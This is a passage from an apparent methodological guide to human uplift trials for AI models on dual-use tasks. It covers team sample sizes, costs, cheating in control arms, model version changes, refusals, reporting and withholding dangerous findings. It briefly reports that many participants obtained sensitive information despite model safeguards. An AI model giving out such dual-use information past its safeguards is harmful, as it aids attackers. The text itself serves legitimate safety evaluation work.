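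Field-specific uplift combines four averages, and detecting one point of it takes 104 teams, 26 in each of the four arms. Detecting one point of simple uplift in stripped teams takes 26 teams in total. This matches the rule of thumb in *Principles and Guidelines* that comparisons combining four averages need about four times the sample.

### What an exercise costs

Four arms of 13 teams, with three people on each team and 80 hours for each person as in RAND's exercise, come to 4 × 13 × 3 × 80 = 12,480 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $1.25 million. Since the formula squares the difference, halving it makes the exercise four times as large:

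| Smallest detectable uplift | Teams in each arm | Hours | Cost of participants' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 6 | 5,760 | $0.6 million |
| 1 point | 13 | 12,480 | $1.25 million |
| 0.5 points | 51 | 48,960 | $4.9 million |

These figures cover only participants' time. The Active Site trial, with 153 people and 39 four-hour sessions, cost a total of $1.9 million, or about $80 per scheduled participant hour. Most of its participants were undergraduates, and experienced plant scientists and engineers will probably cost more. Four people also worked on the trial for over a year. A staff of that size would add about 8,000 hours a year to the greenhouse exercise, or $800,000 at $100 an hour.

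Much of that staff work costs about the same for 20 teams as for 50, including designing and piloting the task, getting ethical approval, setting up the blocked laptops and training the adjudicators. Spending on participants' pay, plants, AI use and scoring grows with the number of teams. Adding 13 stripped teams with a second AI model would therefore cost about $312,000 in participants' time and little else, because both models can be compared with the same arm without AI. This works only if all the teams work during the same period, before the internet and people's habits change.

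Short tasks are far cheaper. Huang and colleagues planned for 30 teams in each of five arms, but each session lasted only 40 minutes, so 450 students spent about 300 hours in total. Nobody could build and test a vent controller in 40 minutes, though. For a longer exercise, the evaluator can save money in several ways:

| Design | Participants' hours | What the evaluator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Four arms of 13 teams | 12,480 | Nothing |
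| Only the software steps, 16 hours a person | 2,496 | Whether teams see that they need the step and can fit it to the rest |
| Four 20-hour tasks for each team, with 7 teams in each arm | 6,720 | Long projects, and first attempts after the first task |
| No full teams with AI | 9,360 | Field-specific uplift |

Testing only the missing-field steps saves the most. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* similarly left out laboratory work, and it allowed up to 13 hours for its longest tasks. Mouton and colleagues suggest a milder version in which every team starts with the same background information or an outline of a plan. This saves time and removes differences unrelated to AI, but it may also reveal missing-field knowledge.

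A team that does well on one task tends to do well on the others, so giving the same teams more tasks adds less information than recruiting new teams. The figure of seven teams assumes a correlation of 0.3 between a team's scores on different tasks. An evaluator who treated one team's results on four tasks as results from four separate teams would greatly overstate the precision of the result. Teams also learn about software from the AI, so by the fourth task they no longer match the attacker in the profile.

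An evaluator who can't afford any of these can still run a few teams and describe closely what happened. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that the usual rules about statistical power matter less in such descriptive work, though more participants are still better. The evaluator can use a study like this to find where AI's advice goes wrong, but not to support a claim that uplift is small.

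### What goes wrong during the study

In the summer of 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners, who described several faults that can occur even when a design is good on paper.

One problem is that teams in the arm without AI may use it anyway. If a tenth of them secretly do, and benefit as much as the teams given AI, the measured uplift falls by a tenth and the evaluator needs 16 teams in each arm instead of 13. Some interviewees suggested an amnesty after the study, when participants can admit to cheating without losing their pay. Prizes for good results make a study more realistic but also give people a reason to cheat.

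The practitioners also proposed removing teams that broke the rules. Doing so in the main analysis is risky because the teams that cheat may be the ones that were struggling, and removing them would make the arm's results look too good. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends keeping every team in its randomly assigned arm and using what is known about cheating in a second analysis.

The AI may also change during the study. One interviewee, who was preparing a cybersecurity experiment, noticed that a model had started refusing more requests though its name hadn't changed, and the researchers could not go back to the earlier version. If all the teams with AI get the new version on the same day, the comparison remains fair but no longer describes a single model. Hong and colleagues gave everyone in the AI arm two new models partway through the trial, one only days before the end, so their result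 describes access to the leading models of that summer. An evaluator who needs an answer about one model should ask the developer for a fixed version or use an open-weight model.

Skill with AI varies more than most designs allow for. In the same trial, participants' total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. An interviewee from an AI company expected a complete beginner to show little uplift, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning to use the tools. With 13 teams in each arm, chance can put two or three skilled users in the same arm unless random assignment accounts for skill with AI.

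Refusals can turn a test of an AI's knowledge into a test of its safeguards. One of RAND's two chatbots refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to the internet, so its scores do not show how much it could have helped. But in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. Evaluators need a version without safeguards, which Hong and colleagues had, to measure what a model can do, but should leave the safeguards on to measure what the public can get from it. In both cases they should record the number of refusals, because a team that gives up after three has not tested the AI's knowledge.

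### What a report must disclose

Readers often cannot tell what an uplift study did. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that developers' reports may not make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice test or made a detailed plan. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 related studies, which measured human performance for comparison with AI, and also found shortcomings in their methods and reporting.

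A report on a stripped-team or firewall exercise should disclose:

- the attacker's knowledge in each field, money, time and skill with AI
- the number and size of the teams in each arm, their screening scores in both fields, and how many dropped out
- the AI's exact version, tools, budget and safeguards, with the number of refusals
- what the teams without AI could use, and every known breach
- the firewall's rules, the referee's rulings and the results of the leak checks
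- which steps needed the missing field, how long teams had, and how the scoring treated teams that avoided those steps
- the scoring formula, what the adjudicators knew about the arms, and how far they agreed
- the average and SD for each arm, separately for each field and for the join between them
- the main outcome and smallest detectable uplift chosen in advance, with every later change
- who paid for the study, and who could have stopped its publication

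The main finding should fit in a sentence that names the people, the AI, the comparison and the uncertainty. For the greenhouse, it might read: "Among teams of three plant scientists who could not program, access to this model for 80 hours each raised the software score by 1.5 points (95% interval 0.8 to 2.2), compared with the internet alone."

Security can justify withholding the content of a dangerous task, the prompts and replies, and the steps at which AI helped most, since a list of those steps would show an attacker where to use it. The evaluator should still publish the number of teams, the averages, the adjudicators' agreement and any change of model halfway through. For anything left out, the evaluator should give the reason and state who has seen the full version. Paskov and colleagues describe tiered access, in which cleared reviewers see more than the public does. These reviewers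 can rerun the analysis on the original data, which gives outsiders some reason to trust a result they cannot check. If the task is a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one, the evaluator can publish nearly everything.

Each exercise also needs someone to decide what is too dangerous to publish. Hong and colleagues had an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks and authorised publication. Two of the trial's funders were represented on the board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies. Three of the 16 studies the practitioners discussed will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. A board should therefore write its rules for withholding findings before anyone knows the results. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether the board withheld a finding because it was dangerous or because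 it was embarrassing.
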